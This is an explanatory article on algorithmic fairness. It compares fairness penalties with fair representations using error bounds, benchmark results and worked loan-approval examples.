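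YODO needs twice the memory for weights. Over four datasets, it took an average of 36% longer to train than a single fixed model (range 20% to 55%). On a census employment task, a fixed model took 3.53 seconds to train and YODO took 4.25, so 100 fixed models would take 353 seconds. (The paper's abstract swaps the two times.) In most tests, YODO's trade-off curve matched that of 20 separately trained models.

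*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) instead adjusts the approval thresholds. The method builds on FairBayes, which trains a model without any fairness measure and then searches for a threshold for each group. With two groups of equal size, the thresholds move symmetrically around 0.5, for example to 0.6 for the favored group and 0.4 for the other.

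This lowers accuracy because the bank now refuses some favored applicants who would probably repay. Refusing someone with a 59% chance of repaying reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18, while refusing someone with a 51% chance reduces it by only 0.02. If the allowed gap grows and the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.55, the bank approves the first applicant again and recovers most of the lost accuracy.

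The GFB method trains the encoder to create more cases like the first applicant. An extra loss term pulls scores that lie between 0.5 and the fairest threshold toward that threshold, while the head trains only to predict the label. The researchers' theorem covers how much accuracy the bank regains as the limit loosens, but it doesn't guarantee that the strictest version of the model is as accurate as it would be without the extra term.

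The table compares GFB with FairBayes, YOTO and two methods that need a new run for every trade-off, EPO and FairBiNN. EPO balances the gradients of accuracy and fairness, and FairBiNN trains some layers for accuracy and others for fairness. Hypervolume is the area covered by a method's accuracy and parity-gap results, so higher is better. The times are for CelebA on an NVIDIA A100.

| Method | One training run | Ten trade-offs | Hypervolume, CelebA | Hypervolume, COMPAS |
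|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 76 min | 12.7 h | 0.773 | 0.819 |
| FairBiNN | 37 min | 6.2 h | 0.692 | 0.841 |
| YOTO | 30 min | 30 min | 0.607 | 0.644 |
| FairBayes | 30 min | 30 min | 0.726 | 0.760 |
| GFB | 50 min | 50 min | 0.820 | 0.816 |

GFB took about 0.05 seconds to find new thresholds. It had the highest hypervolume on CelebA and Adult, while FairBiNN had the highest on COMPAS and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs.

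YOTO had the lowest hypervolume on all four datasets, although Taufiq and colleagues found its curves consistent with those of separately trained models. Network size may explain this, since Sakata and Fukuchi cite earlier work in which a YOTO network had to be about twice as wide to match separate models.

The times in the table exclude tuning, and GFB has its own settings to tune, including the weight of the extra loss term and several step sizes. Unlike YOTO and YODO, GFB also needs each applicant's group at decision time, and it doesn't support equalized odds.

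Adjustable models make it harder for a representation to save time. If YODO's 36% overhead applies to the bank, one adjustable model takes 13.6 minutes per task and replaces the ten penalized models. If the bank trains ten encoders at 60 minutes each, the representation route would take less total time only from the 167th task. If the bank already knows which encoder setting it wants and trains just one, the representation route takes less time from the fifth task.

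## Why does either route cost accuracy?

A bank has to try several values of λ because narrowing the gap usually lowers accuracy. For demographic parity, part of the reason is that repayment rates can differ between groups. If half of group A would repay but only a quarter of group B would, a bank that approves the same share of both groups must misjudge some applicants, however good its model is. Zhao and Gordon used this to derive a lower bound on error.

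### The lower bound

Suppose 10 of the 20 applicants in a group would repay and the bank approves 13. At least 3 approvals must then go to people who will default. In general, the number of approvals minus the number of repayers equals approved defaulters minus refused repayers. The bank's mistakes are the sum of those two numbers, and a sum of two counts can't be smaller than the difference between them. So in any group

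error rate ≥ |approval rate − base rate|

In the table of forty applicants, group A had 5 mistakes when the minimum was 3, and group B had 5 when the minimum was 1.

Now go from A's base rate to B's in three steps: from A's base rate to A's approval rate, from there to B's approval rate, and from there to B's base rate. Together the steps must cover at least the direct distance, so

base-rate gap ≤ error in A + parity gap + error in B

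and therefore

error in A + error in B ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 25% and the model approves them at equal rates, their error rates must sum to at least 25 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 12.5% or more. When approval rates differ, the minimum sum is the base-rate gap minus the parity gap. The bank's original model had a parity gap of 35 points, which makes that minimum negative, so the bound doesn't constrain the model's error rates.

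The derivation uses only decisions and labels, so it holds for any model. For a penalized classifier, the parity gap in the formula is the one that classifier reaches. For a fair representation Z, the statistical distance between the groups' representations can replace the parity gap, because no head's parity gap can exceed that distance. If the distance is 5 points and the base-rate gap is 25, the groups' error rates sum to at least 20 points for any head trained on Z.

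### The bound on Adult

In the version of Adult that Shkabrii and colleagues used, the base-rate gap between men and women is 19.8 points, and their method reached a parity gap of 1.0 point. Its error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 18.8 points, the difference between the two gaps.

Plain training on Adult already exceeds this minimum by 8.7 points, so the bound does not require the sum of the two groups' error rates to rise. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network had an error rate of about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women, a sum of 27.5 points. Its overall error was 15.7%, close to the 14.7% in the benchmark by Han and colleagues.

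The 8.7 points are slack in the bound, which counts only the mistakes that follow from approving too many or too few people in a group. Real classifiers make mistakes in both directions, because age, education and occupation don't fully determine income. They can change which people they get wrong without getting many more wrong. The bound therefore can't establish that a parity gap of 1.0 lowers accuracy on Adult, but the slack doesn't show that parity leaves accuracy unchanged either.

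Zhao and Gordon also trained the network against an adversary whose task was to predict sex from the last hidden layer. The table shows their results in percentage points. The lower bound is calculated from the base-rate gap in their version of the data, which is 19.7 points.

| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
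| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

With a weight of 5, the parity gap fell by almost 16 points and overall error rose by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but narrowed the gap by just 0.4 points more. The bound barely moved, so it doesn't explain most of that additional error. Zhao and Gordon describe the results as consistent with their theory, but the test is weak because the sum of errors was at least 13 points above the bound in every run.

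The bound also gives both groups equal weight, while overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger one. Women are about a third of the records in Adult. A model given everyone's true income could reach a parity gap of 1.0 by misclassifying 18.8% of the women and none of the men, and it would still classify about 94% of people correctly.

### The lowest possible error

The smallest possible loss of accuracy depends on how predictable the labels are. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate this minimum from each person's group and probability of a positive label.

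Suppose four applicants in group A have repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in group B have 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The most accurate rule approves everyone above 0.5, which means three people in A and one in B. Its expected error rate is 25% in A and 30% in B. The most accurate way to equalize approvals is to refuse the applicant at 0.6 and approve the one at 0.4, which raises the error rates to 30% and 35%. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points, even though the unconstrained rule's error rates already sum to 55 points, well above the 25 that Zhao and Gordon's bound requires for this gap in base rates.

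This is the same trick of moving thresholds that FairBayes uses. Sharma and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that the best rule has one threshold per group:

½ + λ/(2p_A) for the favored group and ½ − λ/(2p_B) for the other

Here p is the group's share of the population. With men at 67% and women at 33%, λ = 0.1 gives thresholds of about 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women. The women's threshold moves twice as far because approving one more woman changes the women's approval rate about twice as much as refusing one man changes the men's. Varying λ gives the lowest possible error at each parity gap.

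Sharma and colleagues used probabilities from a logistic regression to compute an error curve on Adult. It lay below the curves of a fairret penalty, exponentiated gradient and a method that tunes thresholds after training. A fourth method had an even lower curve for demographic parity, but it optimizes a different quantity, which may be unreachable. Several methods had error well above the minimum even where the fairness limit was loose, which suggests that some of their accuracy loss comes from the method rather than from fairness.

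A better model of income could lower the whole curve, and a bank that can't ask applicants for their group may face a higher minimum than estimated.

The loss of accuracy tends to grow with the base-rate gap. Shkabrii and colleagues tested this by resampling CelebA so that only the gap in smiling between men and women changed. Their method lost 0.9 points of average precision with a 5-point gap and 6.7 points with a 45-point gap. In most of these tests the method cut the parity gap by about half, so it also had to remove more disparity when the base-rate gap was wide.

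### Information that later tasks need

A fairness penalty reduces accuracy on the task it was added for, whereas a fair representation reduces accuracy on every later task that uses it, including tasks where the difference between groups is legitimately relevant.

Suppose a health insurer publishes an encoder that perfectly hides whether a patient is over 65, and a hospital uses it to predict dementia. In this example, dementia affects 12% of the older patients and 1% of the younger ones. Every head must flag the same share of both groups. Flagging 12% gives at least 11 in every 100 younger patients a false alarm, while flagging 1% misses at least 11 of the 12 cases among every 100 older patients. A better head or more training data can't avoid these errors, because no calculation on Z can recover what the encoder removed.

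Accuracy can fall even when the base rates are equal and the bound is therefore zero. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and mechanics, most nurses are women, most mechanics are men, and half of each occupation is over 40. In a later task, the positive label applies to nurses over 40 and mechanics under 40. The base rate is 50% for both sexes, but if the encoder hides sex by deleting occupation, a head trained on its output can do no better than guessing.

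This loss occurs because the encoder is trained before the task is known. An encoder trained for that label could have kept the label itself, which contains no information about sex. Without the label, training doesn't favor keeping that particular combination of age and occupation.

In the experiments of Shkabrii and colleagues with frozen image models, average precision fell by 3.7 to 4.4 points on the task the encoder was trained for, and by about as much on the later task. Whoever uses the encoder for the later task gets the lower precision without having chosen the trade-off.

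### Matching the groups within each label

Equalized odds avoids part of this cost. Under equalized odds, the parity gap equals the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR), the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Putting this into the bound gives

error in A + error in B ≥ base-rate gap × (FNR + FPR)

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is 1 − TPR. The right-hand side shrinks as the classifier improves and is zero for a perfect one.

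Zhao and colleagues' conditional alignment uses two adversaries to match the distribution of the representation Z across groups within each label, but the overall distributions may differ.

Suppose an encoder puts 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters from both groups in the first of two cells. If 50% of group A and 25% of group B repay, the first cell holds 50% of group A and 30% of group B. A classifier that approves only the first cell satisfies equalized odds and misclassifies 10% of each group, so the two error rates sum to 20 percentage points. An encoder trained for demographic parity would have to remove the difference in how many of each group the first cell holds, and with equal approval rates the error rates would sum to at least 25 points.

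A lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee small errors, because even a useless classifier can satisfy equalized odds. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under equalized odds, the two groups' error rates add up to at most twice the sum of the false negative and false positive rates. They therefore train the head to reduce both rates with equal weight, however rare one label is.

On Adult, this was the only method tested that nearly closed the gap in error rates between men and women, which stayed at around 12 points for the others. It also raised the total error noticeably, because only about a quarter of the people have a positive label and the method gives that group as much total weight as the rest. On COMPAS, where the labels are almost evenly split, it lost the least accuracy of the fair-representation methods. All of these methods lost some accuracy as the fairness weight rose.

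Equalized odds also lowers accuracy when one group's label is harder to predict. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, explains that if accuracy can't improve for the worst-off group, equalizing errors requires making the model worse for the others.

### A kernel measure of the conflict

Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, measure the conflict between the two criteria on the representation itself, before anyone chooses a head. Their statistic, EO_k, reweights one group so that both have the same mix of labels, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' representations. For a kernel scaled to a maximum of ¼, they proved that

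largest parity gap of any head ≥ base-rate gap × β − EO_k

The heads come from a broad class of functions defined by the kernel. β measures how well these heads can separate the two labels within the reweighted group. Their balanced accuracy on that group is at most (1 + β)/2.

If the base-rate gap is 0.2, β is 0.6 and EO_k is 0.02, some head must have a parity gap of at least 0.10. This fits the earlier formula, which gives a gap of 0.12 for a head with equalized odds, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. The result extends that formula from one classifier to a whole representation and allows for imperfect matching. Lowering the limit requires making Z worse at predicting the label or letting EO_k grow. If the base rates are equal, EO_k is exactly the largest parity gap, and the conflict disappears.

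Ni and Huo also show that the error in estimating EO_k² from n people shrinks roughly as 1/√n, even when training has searched over many encoders. Their work is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

EO_k can miss violations of equalized odds because it adds the differences for the two labels before taking the magnitude of the sum, so the differences can cancel. Suppose that, after reweighting, half of each group repays. In group A, all the repayers are in cell 1 and all the defaulters are in cell 2, and in group B the reverse is true. Both groups are split evenly between the cells, so EO_k is zero, but a head that approves cell 1 approves every repayer in A and none in B. Computing a separate discrepancy for each label, as the two adversaries do, would detect this.

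### When the labels are wrong

The accuracy losses so far are measured against recorded labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, some of the measured loss may not mean that the predictions are worse.

Suppose 10 of 20 people in each group would truly repay, but the bank's records wrongly mark 5 of the good borrowers in group B as bad. A model that copies the records matches all of them but judges only 87.5% of people correctly. A model that approves the 10 true repayers in each group matches 87.5% of the records and judges everyone correctly. The recorded repayment rates differ by 25 points, so under Zhao and Gordon's bound a fair model must disagree with some of the records. The true rates are equal, so the bound doesn't require a fair model to misjudge anyone.

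*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that systematically biased labels for a disadvantaged group consistently made models worse for that group, and that flipping even a small share of labels could widen the gap in true-positive rates. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) therefore aims for low error on unbiased labels, and models how the bias arose to train toward that goal. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, other researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in their existing data.

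Han and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report average precision and the area under the ROC curve alongside accuracy. That helps only a little, since both measures use the same labels as accuracy.

How much of the loss this argument removes depends on how biased the labels are. If the true base rates were 50% and 40%, equal approval rates would still force the two groups' true error rates to sum to at least 10 percentage points. The developer usually can't observe the true rates, so any model of the bias is an assumption. The argument is also weaker for Adult, whose labels are incomes that people reported to the census, than for loan records shaped by a bank's own refusals. Even if the pay gap in those incomes is unjust, a model that predicts high incomes equally often for men and women will be wrong more often about what people earn.

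## Which route keeps more accuracy at the same level of fairness?

Both routes can reduce accuracy. When the task is known in advance, penalties have usually kept more accuracy than the older representation methods at the same parity gap. The differences are often small, though, and tuning can reverse them.

### How to compare methods fairly

Suppose plain training gives the bank 82% accuracy. The bank then trains three models with a fairness penalty, one each at a low, medium and high fairness weight, and three on fair representations at the same three levels.

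| Method | Low weight | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 81%, gap 12 | 80%, gap 5 | 76%, gap 1 |
| Representation | 81%, gap 10 | 79%, gap 4 | 77%, gap 3 |

The bank could choose either of the same two models, depending on its selection rule. If it wants the smallest gap among models with at least 77.9% accuracy (95% of plain training's), it would choose the representation, which has a gap of 4 points against the penalty's 5. If it wants the highest accuracy among models with a gap of at most 5 points, it would choose the penalty, which has 80% accuracy against the representation's 79%.

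On the full curves, the two routes tie at a gap of 4 points. The bank could use the medium-weight penalized model for a randomly chosen three quarters of applicants and the high-weight one for the rest. If both models favor the same group, the average accuracy is 79% and the gap is 4 points, the same as with the representation.

A good comparison therefore needs several fairness weights for each method and a stated selection rule. Researchers should apply the rule to validation data, because choosing on test data favors lucky runs. Every method also needs the same data split, a comparable network and a similar amount of tuning. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies earlier fairness papers reported on Adult differed by up to 17 points, which they attribute to inconsistent data preparation and splitting.

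Researchers also have to report the gap together with utility, because a useless model can have a gap of zero. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, applied LFR, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, to several datasets. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants of whom 700 were good risks, LFR's output labeled everyone a good risk, so the gap was zero. On COMPAS, LFR cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161 out of 5,278. The difference between the groups' positive rates fell from 13.5 points to 0.8 only because positive labels became rare, and one group's rate was still about 79% of the other's.

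### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

The largest comparison, the Fair Fairness Benchmark by Han and colleagues, covers 14 prediction tasks, ten on tabular data and four on face photographs, plus a smaller test on text. Within each task, all methods used the same type of network, data preparation and training schedule. Five of the seven methods were penalties: three on gaps between group averages, one based on Kamishima's prejudice index and one based on HSIC. The other two were adversarial debiasing, where the adversary takes the predictions as input, and LAFTR, the only representation method.

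To combine datasets in one plot, Han and colleagues divided each method's utility and fairness scores by those of plain training. The HSIC penalty had the best trade-off overall. It narrowed the fairness gaps on tabular data with little loss of accuracy, but both its fairness and its utility were lower on images. Batch size may be part of the reason, since the image runs used batches of 128 and most tabular runs used 1,024 or 4,096.

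Changing the weight in adversarial debiasing had no consistent effect, and the results were scattered across the plots. LAFTR's fairness measures were the most stable during training, which makes it easier to decide when to stop. This doesn't mean LAFTR had a good trade-off, because a model's fairness gap can be stable but large.

Some of the datasets are poor tests of any method. Over ten runs of plain training on German Credit, the parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. On a census task about whether people had moved house, the gap was only 0.2 points, which leaves almost nothing to improve.

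The benchmark dates from 2023, covers few newer representation methods and did not test FARE, FCRL or Fair Normalizing Flows. Another weakness is that Han and colleagues varied the fairness weight but used one batch size and learning rate for each dataset. Penalties have also changed since then. Liu and colleagues report that their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is less sensitive to its settings than earlier penalties. Shkabrii and colleagues apply HSIC to the embedding instead of the predictions and describe the resulting trade-offs as competitive.

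### Tuning changes the ranking

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) reran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets. They tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size, with three fairness weights for each method.

On the Adult dataset, no method won consistently. HSIC did best with the original settings, but with other settings the prejudice index and the penalty on the parity gap did as well or better. When Ganesh and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and a high learning rate of 0.1, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, but LAFTR and adversarial debiasing still gave good fairness scores.

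HSIC was also not the clear winner on COMPAS and German Credit, the two smallest datasets. A plausible reason is that HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of people, and training on these datasets used small batches. A batch of 32 contains 496 pairs, while a batch of 1,024 contains over 500,000. Averaging over all datasets hid this weakness because most of them were large.

LAFTR generally had poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness but did well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this is because COMPAS has the fewest input columns once categories are converted to columns of zeros and ones, which makes a representation easier to learn. This explanation is doubtful, because Han and colleagues list 405 columns for COMPAS after that conversion, compared with 101 for Adult and 58 for German Credit.

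Ganesh and colleagues then kept only each method's best runs, those that no other run of the same method beat on both accuracy and fairness. Several methods were now competitive on almost every dataset, and on German Credit all seven were. This comparison suits a bank that can tune its method, but it favours methods whose results vary more between runs. Seven settings and three weights give 21 runs per random seed. On Adult, the parity gap of plain training has a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, so the fairest of 21 runs that differed only by chance would typically have a gap about 1.3 points smaller than average. On German Credit, chance could produce a much larger difference.

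When the trade-offs are this close, other differences, such as running time, can decide which route to use. Ganesh and colleagues timed both routes with the same code. On ACSIncome, plain training and the parity-gap penalty each took 7 minutes 10 seconds, LAFTR took 9 minutes 30 seconds and HSIC took 9 minutes 50 seconds. Over ten datasets, LAFTR and HSIC each added between nothing and about 50% to the running time. The equal-opportunity penalty also took 9 minutes 50 seconds on ACSIncome, though it needs hardly any more arithmetic than the parity-gap penalty, so part of the extra time probably comes from the code.

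The methods also differ in how arbitrary individual decisions are. Ganesh and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy and measured the share of people whose prediction depended on the choice of model. On the Adult dataset, the share was 17% with plain training, 28% with HSIC, 30% with the parity-gap penalty, 32% with LAFTR and 47% with adversarial debiasing.

### Scores, decisions and better labels

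*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten methods by the best performance each reached within a set limit on unfairness. It measures unfairness with fairret's violations, which are relative to the overall rate. The ten methods include three penalties (two fairrets and the prejudice index) and two representation methods (LFR and LAFTR).

The table shows accuracy on a census task, predicting whether a person has public health insurance. The sensitive attributes are sex, age and race, and the limit applies to whichever has the largest violation. A dash means no model met the limit. Group thresholds, the post-processing method, set one cutoff per group and so require each person's group at decision time.

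| Method | Limit 0.10 | Limit 0.30 | Limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairret, norm | – | – | 78.9% |
| Fairret, projection | – | – | 78.9% |
| Prejudice index | – | – | 78.9% |
| LAFTR | – | – | 78.6% |
| LFR | – | – | – |
| Group thresholds | 77.5% | 78.3% | 78.9% |

Plain training reached 78.8% accuracy with a violation of 0.50, so the only limit the penalties and LAFTR met required almost no improvement. Group thresholds met the stricter limits and lost about one point of accuracy. This fits Cruz and Hardt's earlier finding that changing the data or the training never beat group thresholds on the best available models.

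The ranking reversed when Defrance and colleagues measured fairness on scores instead of yes/no decisions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Plain training reached 81.2%. The projection fairret matched it at every limit, while group thresholds fell to between 68% and 70%. LAFTR fell to 74.6% under one of the limits, and LFR reached only 63.0% at the limits it met. Penalties kept more performance than representations in this test, but measuring fairness on scores favors the fairrets because they train on scores.

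The measured violation also depends on how the groups are defined. For the same plain model, the violation measured on scores was 0.046 with two groups and 0.48 with every combination of sex, age and race.

Defrance and colleagues also tested whether the trade-off persists with better labels. They trained models on records of 856 students, using people's guesses of the students' school results as labels, and assumed these guesses were biased. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against such guesses but more accurate when tested against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, but this means a method can rank first on an ordinary benchmark partly by reproducing biased labels well.

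### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* is the most recent comparison of both routes. It used over 10,000 GPU hours on seven image datasets, with the optimizer, learning rate and method settings tuned separately for each method and dataset. It tested two penalties: GapReg, which penalizes the gap between groups' average scores, and MCDP, which penalizes the gap between groups at the threshold where it is largest. It also tested two representation methods, LAFTR and FSCL. FSCL is a contrastive method that pulls together the representations of people with the same label from different groups.

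The table shows three of the datasets. CelebA has "wavy hair" as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. HAM10000 and Fitz17k are sets of skin photographs, with age and skin type as their respective sensitive attributes. Utility is accuracy for CelebA and AUROC for the others. The parity gaps are 100 minus the paper's parity scores, in points.

| Method | CelebA utility | CelebA gap | HAM10000 utility | HAM10000 gap | Fitz17k utility | Fitz17k gap |
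|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.6 | 32.8 | 88.4 | 18.5 | 89.7 | 5.5 |
| GapReg | 85.6 | 24.1 | 85.0 | 3.3 | 89.6 | 3.6 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 6.9 | 83.0 | 0.4 | 91.7 | 3.9 |
| LAFTR | 86.6 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 9.0 | 91.0 | 5.5 |
| FSCL | 85.6 | 30.3 | 89.4 | 22.4 | 90.7 | 4.7 |

On CelebA, GapReg and FSCL had the same accuracy, but GapReg's fairness gap was 6 points smaller. On Fitz17k, MCDP had higher utility and a smaller gap than either representation method. On HAM10000, neither route was clearly better, because the penalties narrowed the gap most but also lost the most utility, and LAFTR's result was close to the line between the results of plain training and GapReg.

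The penalties' results might differ under another rule for selecting models. The researchers chose a strong plain model as the baseline. Among each fairness method's models that were more accurate than the baseline for both groups, they chose the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between the groups. If there were none, they accepted a model that helped one group at the other's expense, and failing that, one that harmed both as little as possible. The rule doesn't use the parity gap, so the table doesn't show the smallest gap each method can reach at a given accuracy.

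The representation methods did better by the researchers' own criterion. On test data, FSCL was more accurate than the baseline for both groups on four of the seven datasets, LAFTR on three, MCDP on two and GapReg on none. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training photographs and has no fairness objective, was more accurate for both groups on all seven, but it barely changed the parity gap on CelebA.

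In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on a wider range of tables, using 44 datasets that gave 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. LFR and adversarial debiasing often ranked well, but their positions varied considerably and no method consistently ranked first. LFR sometimes failed to converge or gave everyone the same label. Many interventions changed the scores by no more than 0.01 compared with a plain logistic regression.

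The 5,440 models are eight methods (including the plain one) times 136 combinations times five seeds, so each method had one setting and the study compares single points rather than curves. Its most useful result is that every method's effect on the equalized-odds gap depended strongly on how well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute, whereas the base-rate gap mattered for only some methods.

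### How far are representations from the best possible trade-off?

These benchmarks all compare methods with each other, so even the best method may be far from what is possible. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates the best achievable curve with a method called U-FaTE. The paper distinguishes the data-space trade-off, which is the best any model can do with the available inputs X, from the label-space trade-off, which is the best a model could do if it saw the true label and the group. The label-space trade-off therefore depends only on how the label and the group are related.

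U-FaTE estimates the data-space curve by learning a series of representations:

1. A neural network, ResNet-18 in the experiments, turns each input into features.
2. An encoder turns the features into Z. The computer solves for the encoder that maximizes (1 − λ) × dependence(Z, Y) − λ × dependence(Z, S), using a kernel measure similar to HSIC.
3. The computer holds the encoder fixed and updates the network by gradient descent, then repeats both steps for each mini-batch.
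4. After training, a small classifier learns to predict the label from Z, which gives one accuracy and one gap.

Repeating this for many values of λ between 0 and 1 traces the curve. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the method measures dependence on S among people with the same label.

The encoder in step 2 has an exact solution, which avoids the instability of training against an adversary. The solution ranks directions in the features by their value in the objective. Suppose one direction has a dependence of 0.5 on the label and 0.3 on the group, and another has 0.4 on the label and 0.05 on the group. At λ = 0.1 they score 0.42 and 0.355, so the first ranks higher. At λ = 0.5 they score 0.10 and 0.175, so the second ranks higher.

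For the label-space curve, the network also receives Y and S as inputs. The curve stays near 100% accuracy under equalized odds, because a model that copies the true label has no equalized-odds gap. Under demographic parity, accuracy falls when base rates differ between groups, as Zhao and Gordon's lower bound implies.

Dehdashtian and colleagues used these estimates to compare three representation methods on FairFace, a set of face photographs, with sex as the label and race as the sensitive attribute. ARL trains against an adversary, OptNet-ARL solves for the adversary exactly instead of training it, and FairHSIC penalizes the HSIC between Z and S. Gaps are in percentage points, and each pair of columns comes from models trained for the criterion it reports.

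| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARL | 92.5% | 6.1 | 93.4% | 1.3 |
| FairHSIC | 91.4% | 5.9 | 91.0% | 1.3 |
| OptNet-ARL | 93.3% | 5.8 | 92.9% | 1.7 |
| U-FaTE, data-space estimate | 94.4% | 3.1 | 96.2% | 0.3 |

All three methods were less accurate and less fair than the estimate. On CelebA, with "high cheekbones" as the label, ARL covered the whole range of gaps but varied most between runs. FairHSIC and OptNet-ARL came close to the best accuracy in most cases, but no setting of their weights reached the smallest gaps.

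The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the curves without holding out a test set, so the estimates can include some overfitting. They also didn't test any penalties on predictions, so the experiment doesn't show which route is closer to the limit. It does suggest that the representation route can do better than these three methods, since U-FaTE itself learns a representation.

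Dehdashtian and colleagues then evaluated over 1,000 pretrained image models, none trained for this fairness goal. More than 100 were versions of CLIP, which classified the photographs without further training. On CelebA, these were far from the data-space curve. For more than 900 supervised models, the researchers trained a logistic classifier on the representations. The best of these models reached the CelebA curve, but only where the gaps between groups were wide, at over 11 points for equal opportunity and equalized odds and over 20 for demographic parity.

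On FairFace, a few supervised models beat the data-space estimate. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest this is because the models had learned from additional data, such as large collections of labeled images. U-FaTE is also not guaranteed to find the best solution, so part of the models' advantage may come from an estimate that was too low.

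## Does a fair representation stay fair when others use it?

Most of the comparisons so far evaluate a representation with one head trained on one known task. A fairness penalty doesn't limit the gap for any other head, because a new head can use whatever information about S remains in the encoder's output. A fair representation is meant to guarantee a small gap for every head, including one trained by someone who wants to discriminate.

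*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) proposes a system of oversight that depends on this promise. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, holds people's records and their sensitive attributes, and releases a cleaned version of the records. A data user, such as a bank, trains its classifier only on the cleaned version. The bureau gives a regulator a guarantee about fairness and the bank a guarantee about how much predictive performance it can lose. The bureau doesn't need the bank's repayment labels.

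The bank cares mainly about predicting repayment. McNamara and colleagues point out that the bank may even have a reason to test the cleaned data with a weak classifier, because a weak classifier can make the data look fair. Testing a few classifiers is therefore not enough, and the guarantee has to cover every possible one.

### The best adversary limits every head

The limit that LAFTR's adversary places on every head works because an adversary can copy any head. The same argument works with balanced accuracy. If a head g approves (1) or refuses (0) each applicant, and "approve" is read as a guess of "group A", its balanced accuracy is

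BA(g) = ½ × [P(g = 1 | A) + P(g = 0 | B)]

Since P(g = 0 | B) = 1 − P(g = 1 | B), this rearranges to

2 × BA(g) − 1 = P(g = 1 | A) − P(g = 1 | B)

The right-hand side is the difference in approval rates. If it is negative, reading "approve" as "group B" makes it positive. No adversary has a higher balanced accuracy than the best one, h*, so

parity gap of any head ≤ 2 × BA(h*) − 1

Suppose an encoder sorts applicants into three cells.

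| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of group B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Larger share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In each cell, the best adversary predicts the group that has the larger share of its members there. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6, so no head can have a parity gap above 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. A head that approves only the first cell reaches this limit because it approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

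The bound limits the difference between approval rates but not their ratio. A head that approves only the third cell approves 20% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 50%, which breaks the 80% rule. If some cell held 1% of group A and nobody from group B, a head that approved only that cell would have a gap of only 1 percentage point but a ratio of zero. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate bound for the ratio, which depends on the most lopsided cell.

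### FARE's certificate

The bound requires the best adversary's balanced accuracy in the whole population, but the bank has only a sample. With a neural encoder, it can train an adversary, but a better one might exist. With FARE's cells, the bank can work out the best adversary directly from the counts, but the counts still vary by chance. Jovanović and colleagues allow for this in three steps, each on different data:

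1. Use the training records to bound each group's share of the population.
2. Use held-out validation records to bound the adversary's balanced accuracy within each cell.
3. Use test records to bound the average of those figures over the population.

The three steps can fail with probabilities of at most 0.5%, 4% and 0.5%, so the final bound holds with 95% confidence. It needs no assumptions about the shape of the data or the type of head.

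Suppose the two groups in the example are known to be equally large. The adversary's accuracy in each cell is then the larger group's share of that cell: 62.5%, 50% and 66.7%. With 2,000 validation records, the upper limits on these shares are 66.7%, 55.1% and 71.4%. Their average, weighted by cell size, is 64.6%, and the margin from a further 2,000 test records raises it by 0.6 points to 65.2%. The certificate is 2 × 0.652 − 1 = 0.30, compared with a true limit of 0.20. With 200,000 records in each set, the certificate would be 0.21.

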